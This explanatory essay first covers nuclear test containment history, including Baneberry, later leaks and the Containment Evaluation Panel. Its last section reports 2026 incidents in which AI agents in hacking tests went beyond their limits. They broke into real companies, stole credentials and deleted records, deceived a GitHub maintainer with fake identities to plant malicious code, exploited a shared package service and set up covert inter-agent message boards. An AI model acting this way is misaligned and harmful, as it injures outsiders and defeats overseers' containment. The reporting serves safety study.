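The Baneberry device went off on December 18, 1970, in a drill hole on Yucca Flat, a valley at the Nevada site. The crew had had a lot of trouble drilling the hole and keeping it in shape, which nobody recognized at the time as a sign of wet clay. The planners considered the site favourable because the ground seemed likely to transmit the shock well and squeeze shut the pipe that ran up to the instruments. Hudson said that some people had questions they would have liked to answer first, but he didn't think any of them had reason to expect a venting.

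The pipe closed as planned. About three and a half minutes after the explosion, gas came out of the ground through a crack later called the Baneberry fault. Hudson concluded, partly from this delay, that hot steam had split the rock open and risen to the surface. A leak up the pipe would have reached the surface in well under a minute. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, stopped testing for seven months.

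The first explanation was that the heat of the explosion had turned undetected water under the site to steam, which then burst out. Later analysts rejected this and pointed to a combination of three features. The water-saturated clay around the device was too weak to support a containment cage, a buried cliff of hard rock nearby reflected the shock back towards the cavity, and a fault close to the site gave the gas a path.

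Weart, who served on the committee that investigated the accident, gave more weight to the water. Saturated ground transmits shock more efficiently than dry, porous ground, so Baneberry shook the earth as much as a much larger explosion would. The usual rules called for burying an explosion of that apparent size deeper. The water also supplied a lot of gas, which he thought kept the pressure in the cavity high for an unusually long time.

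The contractor Systems, Science and Software (S-Cubed) worked out the clay explanation in detail. *A scenario for the containment failure of Baneberry*, its first report on the subject, attributed the failure to clay too weak for a cage to form. Norton Rimer had written this account by the summer of 1975, but officials asked him to limit its distribution because the subject was sensitive. He had to wait until January 1977 to distribute it more widely, after he and others had done further calculations.

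Rimer modelled the ground as three shells around the device. The inner shell was 50 feet thick and had almost no strength. The real ground around the device was about 65% montmorillonite, a soft clay mineral, and up to 25% of its weight was water. The next shell was 120 feet thick and half as strong as the outermost.

He then varied his assumptions to see which explained the weak cage at Baneberry, and found that only the strength of the rock made a real difference. Even when he assumed the strongest ground he thought possible there, the cage came out much weaker than elsewhere. He also divided the gas pressure in the cavity by the peak stress in the cage, to measure how hard the gas pushed against what held it. Baneberry had the highest ratio of all the tests he compared.

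But a model made of round shells can't include a cliff on one side or a fault. John Rambo of Livermore later ran a two-dimensional calculation that included both, along with a layer of very porous ground above the saturated rock. The cage failed on the first run. The shock concentrated the upward motion of the ground as it crossed from the saturated rock into the porous layer. The saturated zone ended at the fault, so the ground moved more on one side of the fault than on the other. A wave of reduced pressure then came back down and pulled apart the weak rock around the cavity.

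Both calculations support the idea that the cage failed, but they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because Rimer and Rambo knew the outcome and used rock properties that others had measured after the accident. Rimer called some of those measurements conflicting. Rambo also recalled that most of the earlier one-dimensional calculations had wrongly shown a cage forming at Baneberry.

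The experts also disagreed about which features had been necessary. Hudson believed the gas would have escaped through another crack without the fault. Weart thought the leak might have required the wet ground, the extra gas and the fault together. Nobody ever settled the matter, and nearly 19 years later the Office of Technology Assessment still called the exact cause a mystery.

### Four predictions that failed for other reasons

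Of the four official failures after Baneberry, three happened in drill holes, and the other, Camphor, was mainly a failure of tunnel hardware. Another test, Midas Myth, released no radioactivity but led to a man's death.

Diagonal Line, on November 24, 1971, leaked because of a known hazard. The ground at the site, in northern Frenchman Flat, contains carbonate minerals, a source of carbon dioxide. Before the test, the Containment Evaluation Panel, the expert group that reviewed every design, concluded that gas would very probably seep out hours or days after the explosion. But it did not expect detectable radioactivity off the site, and officials decided that the test was worth the risk.

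The seep released 6,800 curies, the most of the four failures, and instruments outside the site detected it. The panel had apparently foreseen the mechanism but underestimated its size. Diagonal Line was the last test on Frenchman Flat. The US Geological Survey began checking proposed drill sites for carbonate rock, as well as for the clay, faults and buried hard rock that had caused trouble at Baneberry.

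Riola leaked on September 25, 1980, after the device released only a small fraction of the energy its designers expected. It was buried deep enough for its maximum credible yield, but that depth gave no protection against an explosion that was too weak. A weak explosion is less likely to form a good containment cage, or to bring down the cavity roof and cool the steam. All three drill-hole failures were tests of under 20 kilotons. At Riola the ground did collapse, but a plug in the hole failed and 3,100 curies escaped. The panel had rejected the first site proposed for the test and preferred the one where the leak occurred.

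The Agrini test, on March 31, 1984, used a new stemming plan, which made two members of the panel slightly less confident than the rest. After the explosion, the ground collapsed and left a deep crater 60 feet west of the hole. Gases that had not condensed pushed about 690 curies of radioactivity up through the broken rock, and only instruments on the site detected it. The new stemming may have had little to do with the leak, because the gas came up through the collapsed ground and not through the hole.

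All the radioactive material from Midas Myth, a tunnel test on February 15, 1984, stayed inside the first of the three containment vessels, so the test was successfully contained by the official definition. But three hours after the explosion, the cavity collapsed and a crater opened in the ground above, where people and equipment trailers were standing. Several people were injured, and one later died from complications.

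Nobody had worked out the chance of a crater beforehand, because no tunnel test had ever produced one. Tunnel tests were usually deeper than they needed to be, and the broken rock above the cavity normally stopped well short of the surface. But drill-hole tests of the same yield and depth on Yucca Flat had sometimes left craters. The planners had records of those tests that would have warned them, but they hadn't applied that evidence to tunnel tests. A committee that studied the accident found nothing unusual about the site and concluded that there had been "an appreciable chance" of a crater.

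### Why calculation could not replace experience

Some of these mistakes look avoidable, but even a careful team had only a rough idea of what the ground would do. Carothers said that rock varies at every scale, from molecules to kilometres, and that nobody could afford to take enough samples. Laboratories also couldn't reproduce many of the pressures and temperatures close to a nuclear explosion. Fred App, who worked on containment calculations, said, "We are not truly predictive." He thought that the computer programs were good enough but that the measurements to put into them were lacking.

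Many of the programs also assumed that the ground was symmetrical about an axis, because they came from weapon design and nuclear devices usually are symmetrical. Real ground has faults at odd angles. When Bob Bass of Sandia and his colleagues asked S-Cubed to add a fault to one calculation, they found that a fault in the wrong place destroyed the cage. The usual programs could handle only one fault at a time, and some test areas had several.

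Even so, a calculation could occasionally reveal a danger in the rock that nobody had noticed. Barnwell was a test of between 20 and 150 kilotons on Pahute Mesa in December 1989, and no test in that range had leaked before. Rambo, who was responsible for containment, saw nothing wrong with the site. The measurements from the hole were "straight as a board", and the only oddity was that the last 200 metres had been slow to drill. He ran a calculation only because the device might have been a little too shallow for its largest possible yield, and the hole was too crooked to lower it farther.

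Laboratory tests showed that the rock around the device was about twice as strong as Rambo had guessed. Above it lay a porous layer so weak that he could break samples apart in his hand. In the calculation, when the shock crossed from the hard rock into the soft layer, a strong reflection came back and relieved the stress just as the cage was forming. Barnwell's containment held, but Rambo was among those who believed that it had come very close to failing.

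In both of Rambo's calculations, the problem came from the boundary between wet, dense rock and a porous layer above it, although the rock at Barnwell was unusually strong and the clay at Baneberry was unusually weak. Even careful laboratory tests of a sample from beside the device would not have revealed this problem.

### The Soviet record

*The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) counts 522 Soviet underground tests. Of these, 363 took place at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and 42 on Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands. Most of the others were explosions elsewhere in the country for engineering purposes, such as digging or storage.

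At Semipalatinsk, 50% of the underground tests kept in all their gas, 49% leaked and 1% blew out a crater. In most of the leaking tests, only small amounts of short-lived noble gases reached the air. But in 4% of all the tests, gas accidentally burst out early and under pressure.

The Soviet and American rates are not directly comparable, because the Soviet figure of 49% includes slow seeps of noble gas, which the American definition often left out. But even counting late seeps, less than 4% of American tests after Baneberry had uncontrolled leaks.

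The Soviet authorities also tolerated leaks that American officials would have called failures. They considered a test acceptable if the radiation dose to staff and nearby residents would stay within permitted limits, even after an accident. The Russian text of the 1963 treaty has a word meaning "fallout" where the English text has "debris", which makes it easier to argue that escaping gas is allowed. By that standard, the Semipalatinsk tests broke the treaty only once, in January 1965, when an explosion meant to create a reservoir left identifiable fallout outside the Soviet Union.

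Geology accounts for part of the difference. After Baneberry, the United States held all but one of its tests in the porous rock and sediment of Nevada, which can absorb a lot of gas. Soviet tests were mostly in harder, denser rock with fewer pores, and many were also shallower for their yield. Adushkin and Leith gave the depths of 20 tests in the granite and similar rock of Degelen Mountain, part of the Semipalatinsk site, and only one would have met the later American rule for depth. The granite usually contained less than 1% water, so there was little steam to drive the gas out, and the gas often took hours to emerge.

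Tests in drill holes at Semipalatinsk leaked more often. Of 133 explosions there, 30 released gas within 20 minutes, another 80 did so within about a day, and only 23 released none. Neither depth nor the amount of gas given off by the surrounding rock distinguished those 23 from the tests that leaked. Adushkin and Leith thought the most likely explanation was a thick layer of sand and clay at the surface, together with good stemming. Ten of the leaking tests also had a thick layer, so Adushkin and Leith had to assume that the stemming in those holes was poor.

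In 24 of the 30 early leaks, the gas came up through man-made openings, such as the space around the cables or the hole's metal lining, and burying a test deeper does not close such openings.

Some Soviet accidents came from hazards that were rare in American tests. In May 1974, a device of about 40 kilotons exploded in shale that contained coal. Steam reacted with the hot carbon to make hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Half an hour after the explosion, the gas broke through the floor of the crater and caught fire. A fireball rose several hundred metres, and jets of flame kept breaking out for two hours, some more than a kilometre away. The test staff left their observation post five minutes after the fire began.

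Earlier explosions could also open paths for gas from later ones. In 1973, gas from a test in one Degelen tunnel escaped above another tunnel, where a device had gone off less than three years before. The Office of Technology Assessment looked into a similar worry about Rainier Mesa in Nevada and found the mesa no more likely to leak than Yucca Flat, partly because rock strength matters so little to containment. The Soviet problem was different because earlier explosions had cracked the granite, and gas flows through cracked granite much more easily than through solid granite.

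Novaya Zemlya had the worst record. Only 14 of its 42 underground tests showed no more than very faint signs of radiation. The early tests were in carbonate rock, as at Diagonal Line, and the rock the testers moved to later still held a good deal of water. A double test in 1966 released about 10 million curies, nearly as much as Des Moines. A test in October 1984 released more than a million, about 20 times the American total for 1971 to 1988.

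The same kind of failure happened there twice. In October 1969, gas got past the stemming in a tunnel and escaped along a fault that crossed the tunnel between the stemming and the outer door. About a tenth of the radioactive gas came out, and the staff had to evacuate. The testers apparently changed their methods afterwards, but in 1987 about a tenth of the gas escaped from another tunnel by the same kind of route.

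Adushkin and Leith also listed the 1987 release at only 1,000 curies, which can't be right if a tenth of the gas escaped. By their own figures, a tenth of the gas from a single kiloton would include about 2,700 curies of one type of xenon, and this test was about 70 kilotons. The 1987 venting is strong evidence against the claim by Russian scientists that the tests from 1985 to 1990 showed they had solved the containment problem.

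Faults were hard to plan for even when geologists knew about them. Seismic surveys showed how cracked the rock was in general, but not whether a particular fault would let gas through. Adushkin and Leith concluded that even a detailed study of the faults inside a tunnel might not show this.

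## How did the Containment Evaluation Panel judge a test, and how good was its judgment?

Surveys and calculations could not settle in advance whether a test would leak, so from 1971 the United States had a group of experienced people judge every design. This group, the Containment Evaluation Panel, first met in March of that year, three months after Baneberry. Of the more than 200 tests that went ahead up to 1988, four leaked, and the panel's members had been confident about all four. The failure rate was low, but it is harder to say how much the panel contributed to that.

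The Atomic Energy Commission created the Containment Evaluation Panel by reorganising an older group, the Test Evaluation Panel, and adding experts in geology and groundwater. Tom Scolman, a former test director at Los Alamos, said that nobody had worried much about getting a test past the old panel, but that people "worried mightily" about the new one.

### From a proposed hole to a decision

In the 1980s, a laboratory planning a drill-hole test first looked for a suitable hole among those already drilled. If there was none, it chose a new site and asked the US Geological Survey for a summary of the geology. The Survey's geologists looked at the structure of the ground, the type of rock and the water content, and checked for features that had caused leaks before. If they found a problem, they might suggest moving the hole a few hundred feet or to another part of the test site.

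Drilling took six to eight weeks. The laboratory then collected rock samples, lowered instruments and cameras down the hole, and wrote a containment plan, usually by adapting a stemming plan that had already worked. The Survey reviewed the data and checked the laboratory's interpretation of the geology.

The laboratory presented its plan to the panel two to three months before the scheduled test date, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program* (1989), another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report. The panel had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six came from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute. The other three to five joined for their expertise in related subjects. Byron Ristvet, who worked on the Defense Nuclear Agency's tests and sat on the panel, compared presenting a plan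 to taking his doctoral oral exams again.

Each member then put a statement on record and chose one of four ratings:

- **A:** high confidence that the test would stay contained.
- **B:** less confidence, but still an adequate degree of it.
- **C:** some doubt.
- **Unable to categorize.**

(Until April 1977 the panel used the Roman numerals I to III, which meant about the same as A to C.)

The chairman summarised the statements and advised the manager of the government's Nevada office whether to proceed, considering only containment. The manager then decided whether to request permission for the detonation, and any request included every member's statement and rating. Irv Williams, who worked in the responsible office in Washington, said the directors there read these closely and sometimes had him ask the panel what it had meant.

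The checks continued after the panel's review. On the day before a test, the laboratory had to report at a formal briefing whether the crew had built everything as planned. For instance, the staff checked readings from temperature sensors in the stemming to see whether the plugs had hardened.

A test called Galena stopped at this stage. Instruments suggested that the material in the hole had shifted and might have left a gap of about 30 feet. The test director, Jim Page, was sure there was no gap, but he couldn't prove it. Officials considered polling the panel's members separately, decided that this wasn't enough, and called a meeting in Las Vegas on a Saturday afternoon. The members assumed the gap was real but judged that the test could go ahead anyway, and the explosion stayed contained.

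### No vote and no veto

The panel never voted, so a majority could not overrule a member who had doubts. Jack House of Los Alamos told the Defense Nuclear Agency's interviewer that a C rating was "the death knell" for a test. Bill Twenhofel of the Geological Survey gave a C to a test called Rousanne because he didn't fully understand a new technique Los Alamos had used to study the site. Laboratory staff travelled to Denver to explain it to him, and he changed his rating.

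The panel could only advise, and the manager was free to ignore it. In practice, the panel's chairman, Carothers, would not forward a plan with a C and would instead suggest that the laboratory come back with more information. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* confirms that up to 1989 no request for permission to detonate had included a C from any member. One test, the American-British Mundo in 1984, went forward with an "unable to categorize".

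The clean record is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only the members' final ratings. Twenhofel first gave Rousanne a C, but his rating improved before the request went to Washington. On Misty Rain, one member at first declined to give a rating, then gave an A after he received more information. A good review should produce such changes if the new information is relevant, but the final ratings don't show how often members started out with doubts.

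The charter barred the panel from considering cost, schedule or the purpose of the test. Williams said the officials who wrote this rule knew people would cut corners. Carothers knew of no laboratory or agency that had challenged the rule, although some of the panel's decisions had caused long delays and considerable expense.

The rule separated judging how likely a test was to leak from deciding whether it was worth the risk. On Diagonal Line, the panel judged the likelihood of a leak, and the officials above it decided whether the test was worth that risk.

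The panel also had to keep a permanent record of its data, discussions and judgments. Billy Hudson of Livermore, an alternate member, called the review a public hearing held in advance, which the public would see only if something went wrong. He thought the review made designers more careful, because nobody wanted their decisions to look stupid afterwards.

Scolman thought that if a test "vented and killed eight thousand sheep in Utah", the testers could use the record to defend themselves by showing that they had considered the proper things. He wondered whether an outsider with some scientific knowledge and no attachment to the old methods should check that they really were the proper things.

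### The ratings before the failures

The Office of Technology Assessment published the panel's ratings for six tests in which something went wrong.

| Test | Ratings before the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Camphor, 1971 | Six of the top grade | Leak, detected only on the site |
| Diagonal Line, 1971 | All A except one B | Leak, detected off the site |
| Riola, 1980 | Eight A | Leak, detected off the site |
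| Midas Myth, February 1984 | Nine A | No leak, but a crater opened and a man later died |
| Agrini, March 1984 | Seven A, two B | Leak, detected only on the site |
| Misty Rain, 1985 | Eight A, one B | Doors failed, no accidental leak to the air |

The panel members' ratings gave almost no warning of trouble with Camphor, Riola and Agrini. Of the 23 ratings for these tests, 21 were the top grade. The other two were Bs for Agrini, from members who were less confident because of its new stemming. They were right to be less confident, though probably for the wrong reason.

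Agreement among eight or nine members was also weaker evidence than it looks. An A was supposed to take every containment feature into account, but members usually commented on their own subjects. Evan Jenkins, a geologist and alternate member, said he felt uncomfortable with the physics, chemistry and engineering and had to rely on his colleagues. So the eight As for Riola were not eight independent checks of the whole design. A larger panel would not have helped to catch a weakness that none of its members knew much about.

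Diagonal Line and Midas Myth show how narrow the panel's question was. Late seeps that stayed on the site did not count as failures, so a member could expect one, as on Diagonal Line, and still give the test an A. The nine As for Midas Myth were correct, but they did not cover the risk of a crater, which a separate safety meeting considered about a week before each test.

### Four leaks in 200 tests

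Assuming 200 tests, four leaks give a failure rate of 2%. With so few failures, the underlying risk could have been much higher or lower, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Also counting the four late seeps doubles the rate to 4%, with an interval from 1.7% to 7.7%.

These intervals assume that every test had the same chance of leaking and that one leak didn't affect the chance of another, which is only roughly true. One of the 31 tunnel tests from 1970 to 1988 leaked, or about 3%, but with so few tests the interval runs from 0.1% to 17%, so it gives little evidence about whether tunnels were riskier than drill holes. The first two leaks came in the panel's first nine months, and the next came almost nine years later. The testers may have improved or just been lucky.

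A good panel should also have given lower ratings to the tests that were more likely to leak. Two of the four leaking tests had at least one B. A B was a useful warning only if Bs were less common among the successful tests, but we can't check this from the published ratings, which cover only tests that went wrong.

### What did the panel stop?

The failure rate of approved tests does not show how many bad designs the panel caught. Suppose the laboratories proposed 220 tests, 24 of which would have leaked, and the panel rejected 20 of those 24. The result would be 200 tests and four leaks. Now suppose the laboratories proposed 200 tests, four of which would have leaked, and the panel approved them all. The record would be the same, even though the panel would have prevented 20 leaks in the first case and none in the second.

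Some evidence suggests that the panel did block or change laboratories' plans. It rejected the original site for the Riola test. The test then leaked at the new site, and nobody can know what would have happened at the old one. Wendell Weart, a former panel member from Sandia, remembered cases in which a laboratory had to significantly change a test's location or design. He was sure that the laboratories would not have made these changes without the panel.

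Testers also found about one drill hole in 25, and one tunnel in 15, unsuitable for the planned test. At those rates, about nine of the tests after Baneberry would have had to move. But the panel can't take credit for all of these, because the laboratory or the Geological Survey may have found the problem before the panel met. A few tunnels, for instance, had to be abandoned when miners ran into a fault or too much water. The laboratory could usually still use an unsuitable hole for a smaller explosion.

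Carothers said the laboratories held back some proposals because they expected the panel to give them trouble. This may have prevented some leaks, but he thought it was a mistake because the panel might have asked for one more calculation and then approved the plan. Bob Bass of Sandia agreed that the rules had begun to dictate which experiments people proposed.

Scolman long believed that the panel would have approved Baneberry if someone had presented it again, but by the time of his interview he thought this extremely unlikely. Carothers saw no chance of it, because he thought the crew's trouble drilling the hole would have been enough for the panel to reject the plan. They were probably right, but the panel was created because of Baneberry and could be expected to recognise a similar test, whereas an unfamiliar hazard was harder to recognise.

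### Was the panel independent?

Most of the institutions that nominated panel members carried out nuclear tests or helped with them. Carothers worked for Livermore, one of the two laboratories whose weapon tests he reviewed. He knew critics suspected that the panel approved tests automatically, and answered that members gave their own judgment and did not represent their employers.

There are better reasons to think the review was serious. Livermore and Los Alamos were rivals, and each had people on the panel who understood the other's work. Scolman said that at least once a year his containment staff came back from a meeting furious, convinced that the panel was harder on Los Alamos than on Livermore. A colleague at Livermore asked him why the Los Alamos people picked on Livermore's staff.

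The members, like everyone who depended on the programme, also had a strong interest in preventing a large leak. Williams thought another Baneberry would end testing in Nevada for good. That risk was a much weaker reason to worry about a small seep that hardly anyone would notice.

The panel got its information from the people it was judging, and I find this more worrying than the members' employers.

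The panel took the laboratories' figures on trust, including the maximum credible yield, which determined how deep the device had to be buried. Joe Hearst of Livermore described preparation meetings at which staff discussed what to leave out of a presentation because it might prompt questions. They kept the extra slides in reserve, and Bob Brownlee, a panel member from Los Alamos, regularly asked to see them.

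Jenkins similarly complained that presenters usually showed an east-west cross-section of the ground but not a north-south one. He disliked signing his name to a plan when he hadn't seen everything. Williams wanted full disclosure to be automatic, because a detail that seemed trivial to one person might look serious to another.

Panel members also relied on the crews to build what the laboratory had described. Ristvet checked the plugs in the tunnels himself before he presented a plan. The members could have done the same, but he knew of none who did.

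### Confidence without a number

The panel never said how small the chance of a leak had to be for confidence in containment to count as "adequate". The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that it could mean one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million, and that supporters and opponents of the programme would choose differently because the choice depends on how much one values testing. The panel can fairly be excused for not choosing, since its charter barred it from weighing the benefits of a test, but the officials who could weigh them didn't set a number either.

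If the true risk had been one in 100 per test, four or more leaks in 200 tests would happen about one time in seven, so that figure is believable. If the risk had been one in 1,000, the chance of so many leaks would be less than one in 10,000, which rules that figure out. Anyone in Washington who took a row of As to mean a one-in-1,000 risk was badly mistaken and could not have discovered the error from the ratings.

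### Experience as a guide

The members judged a test mainly by comparing it with earlier ones, which favoured familiar designs. Carothers told Scolman that if he switched to cheaper stemming and a test then leaked for some unrelated reason, he would never be able to justify the change. Russ Duff, who ran containment research at the contractor S-Cubed, thought this caution wasted a lot of money and that the laboratories did too little to find out why their methods worked.

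A long run of successes also led the panel to question plans less closely. John Rambo of Livermore said that in the early years people were frightened of what they didn't know. Later, he said, plans went through "like a train running past the station", even when one of his calculations had alarmed him.

Brownlee worried about what would happen when the older members retired. He imagined designing a test that was much more likely to fail than usual and trying to get straight As for it. He thought he could succeed only if the chairman and Gary Higgins, another veteran, conspired with him, because they would otherwise notice the risk. He expected that getting such a test past the panel would be much easier in five years.

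### Other reasons for the better record

Much else changed after Baneberry. Crews sealed the cables more thoroughly, geologists studied each site more closely, and the testers stopped using Frenchman Flat. Carothers credited the field crews with preventing small leaks and said the panel knew little about that work. He suggested that perhaps all the panel really did was try to prevent another large venting.

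Many tests would probably have stayed contained without any panel. Duff said that no explosion much larger than about 60 kilotons had ever leaked, even before Baneberry. According to Brownlee, Los Alamos had no leaks after Baneberry while Livermore had two, although the same panel reviewed both laboratories' tests. That difference could easily be chance, but the laboratories' own work mattered too.

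These explanations overlap with the panel's influence. Its members asked about cables and geology at every meeting, so a laboratory that neglected them could expect trouble from the panel. Weart thought some of the improvements would have come anyway, but that the panel made sure of them. Every test after 1971 went through review, so there are no unreviewed tests from the same period for comparison.

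### After the last test

In April 1994, a year and a half after the last nuclear test, the panel held its 204th meeting as an exercise, reviewing an imaginary Livermore experiment called BABA. Staff from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, observed the meeting. Preston (1994), in *Trip Report on DNFSB Staff Observation of the Containment Evaluation Panel (CEP)*, wrote that the panel appeared to give a "comprehensive, independent, and technically-based review". This opinion is useful because it came from outside the testing programme, but it rests on one meeting, at which the panel had no real test to review.

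By February 1996 a Containment Review Panel existed, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1996) called "newly formed". The panel reviewed Rebound-1, a subcritical experiment, which uses nuclear material but sets off no self-sustaining chain reaction. Its members toured the tunnel in Nevada the day before they met.

President Trump revived the question of explosive testing in 2025 when he announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons on an "equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he did not expect this to include explosions (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). The government still maintains its readiness to carry out an underground test (Congressional Research Service 2025).

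In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, would not rule out full-scale underground tests. He told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Landay and Lewis, 2026, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*), so it is unclear whether either panel would have a part in one. Paul Orkild, a geologist with the Geological Survey, had expected a younger generation to struggle without the original panel members' experience, and by 2026 nobody in the United States had contained a nuclear explosion for 34 years.

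## How have AI models got out of capability tests?

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported first, on July 21, then Anthropic on July 30 and AISI, the British government institute, on August 4. A different barrier failed each time. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that nobody knew was open. AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet. OpenAI's models were supposed to have no connection, but forced their way out through a service that supplied them with software.

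### A connection that nobody knew about

Anthropic's cases are seven runs of capture-the-flag exercises between January and July 2026. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. In each run, a single model worked for between about 10 and 34 hours. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection until July, about half a year after the first run.

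Telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it, and in this case the statement probably did harm because it gave the models a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had explained which systems they were allowed to attack.

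Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the seven runs, all against the same company. For the exercise, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real web address. The model had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and broke in. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of all the incidents. In September, it added in a fuller account that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

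Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One of them was a scanner at a security company that routinely checks new software for malware. The model used credentials from the scanner to get into one of the company's databases, though the company had no connection with the exercise.

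An unreleased research model couldn't reach its invented target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it found evidence that the system was real. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and discovered no new software flaws. They did not have to break the sandbox either. The harm depended more on the open connection than on exceptional skill. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data.

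Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found six of the seven attacks, or about one for every 23,500 runs. But the review relied on AI agents to search, and it missed a batch of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found the seventh, the January attack, only in August, while gathering transcripts (records of what a model did) for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

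It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, that showed signs of a connection, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The second search is better evidence than the first because it did not depend on Anthropic knowing beforehand which environments might be online. It still depended on Claude recognising an attack when it read about one. "Nothing else as serious" also did not rule out less serious cases, some of which Anthropic reported in October.

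Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a narrower check of recent tests of unreleased models. The check found that no model had broken through the company's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox. Mistakes in setting up a sandbox are evidently not rare, even if most of them don't lead to a compromise of outside systems.

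In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it put more weight on the models' behaviour, but it still believed that none of the attacks would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. Until METR publishes its findings, the details come from Anthropic's own account.

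### A connection left open on purpose

AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total, and connected them to the open internet. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

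| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

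The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, although it said that some of the actions had limited effects. Anthropic later wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions are fair. AISI found no evidence of a successful attack on anyone's systems, but a maintainer had to deal with a campaign of deception that began inside a government test.

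The barrier between the agents and AISI's own systems held, and none of the agents tried to break through it. But no technical barrier kept them from reaching outsiders over the internet. AISI relied on the models' safety training to keep them within the test. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear with earlier models that such an instruction was needed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Other people's caution prevented the worst outcomes, and AISI admitted that in several cases it did so only narrowly.

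Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine runs (21%), but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files. All the runs could reach GitHub, whatever separated them inside AISI's own systems.

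AISI's ten runs out of 122 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six out of 141,006, because the two totals cover different kinds of runs. AISI had given its models internet access, and nearly two-thirds of its runs used one of the two models that went beyond the test. Anthropic counted every run that might have had a connection, presumably including many in which the model had no reason to look for one.

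Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. In its follow-up investigation in October, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Its July setup had been safe only while the models stayed within the task.

### A service that every sandbox could reach

OpenAI's models were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model is given a software flaw and has to build a working attack that exploits it. Each agent ran in its own container, a closed-off workspace on a larger machine, and OpenAI blocked direct connections to the internet. But the agents still needed packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI ran a copy of a package service called Artifactory on its own network so that the agents could get packages without contacting the public sites themselves.

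This was a reasonable way to avoid giving thousands of agents an internet connection, but it meant that every sandbox could reach a machine that could reach the internet. On July 9, one agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited weaknesses in the package service and reached the internet through it.

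The service also linked the sandboxes to one another. Artifactory is not designed to keep different users' activity apart, and OpenAI had given many of the agents the same login. One agent could therefore leave something on the service for another to find, even though neither could enter the other's container.

OpenAI's technical report traces this use of the service back to May, two months before the attack. On May 8, during a training run, an agent that couldn't open the files it needed tried to reach the internet through the service. It failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent, which needed a protein database, posted a note asking any agent that found the database to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information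 from the board.

In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. Their activity became so heavy that the service stopped working on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes the agents had used. The company restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

By the evening of July 8, agents had a new message board. This time they wrote messages in the names of folders, which they could create with only the permissions needed to install a package. OpenAI's repairs had closed particular routes, but the sandboxes still shared a service, and resetting it couldn't undo what the models had learned. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained it while the first board was in use, and concluded that this training had rewarded it for improvising ways to communicate.

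A simple calculation shows how much the separation mattered. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out on their own. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the sandboxes are truly separate, the other agents learn nothing from a success, and on average one agent escapes. If the agents can share what they find, one success lets all 1,000 out, and the average rises to about 630. Each sandbox is just as strong in the second case, so a tester who examined any one of them would see no difference.

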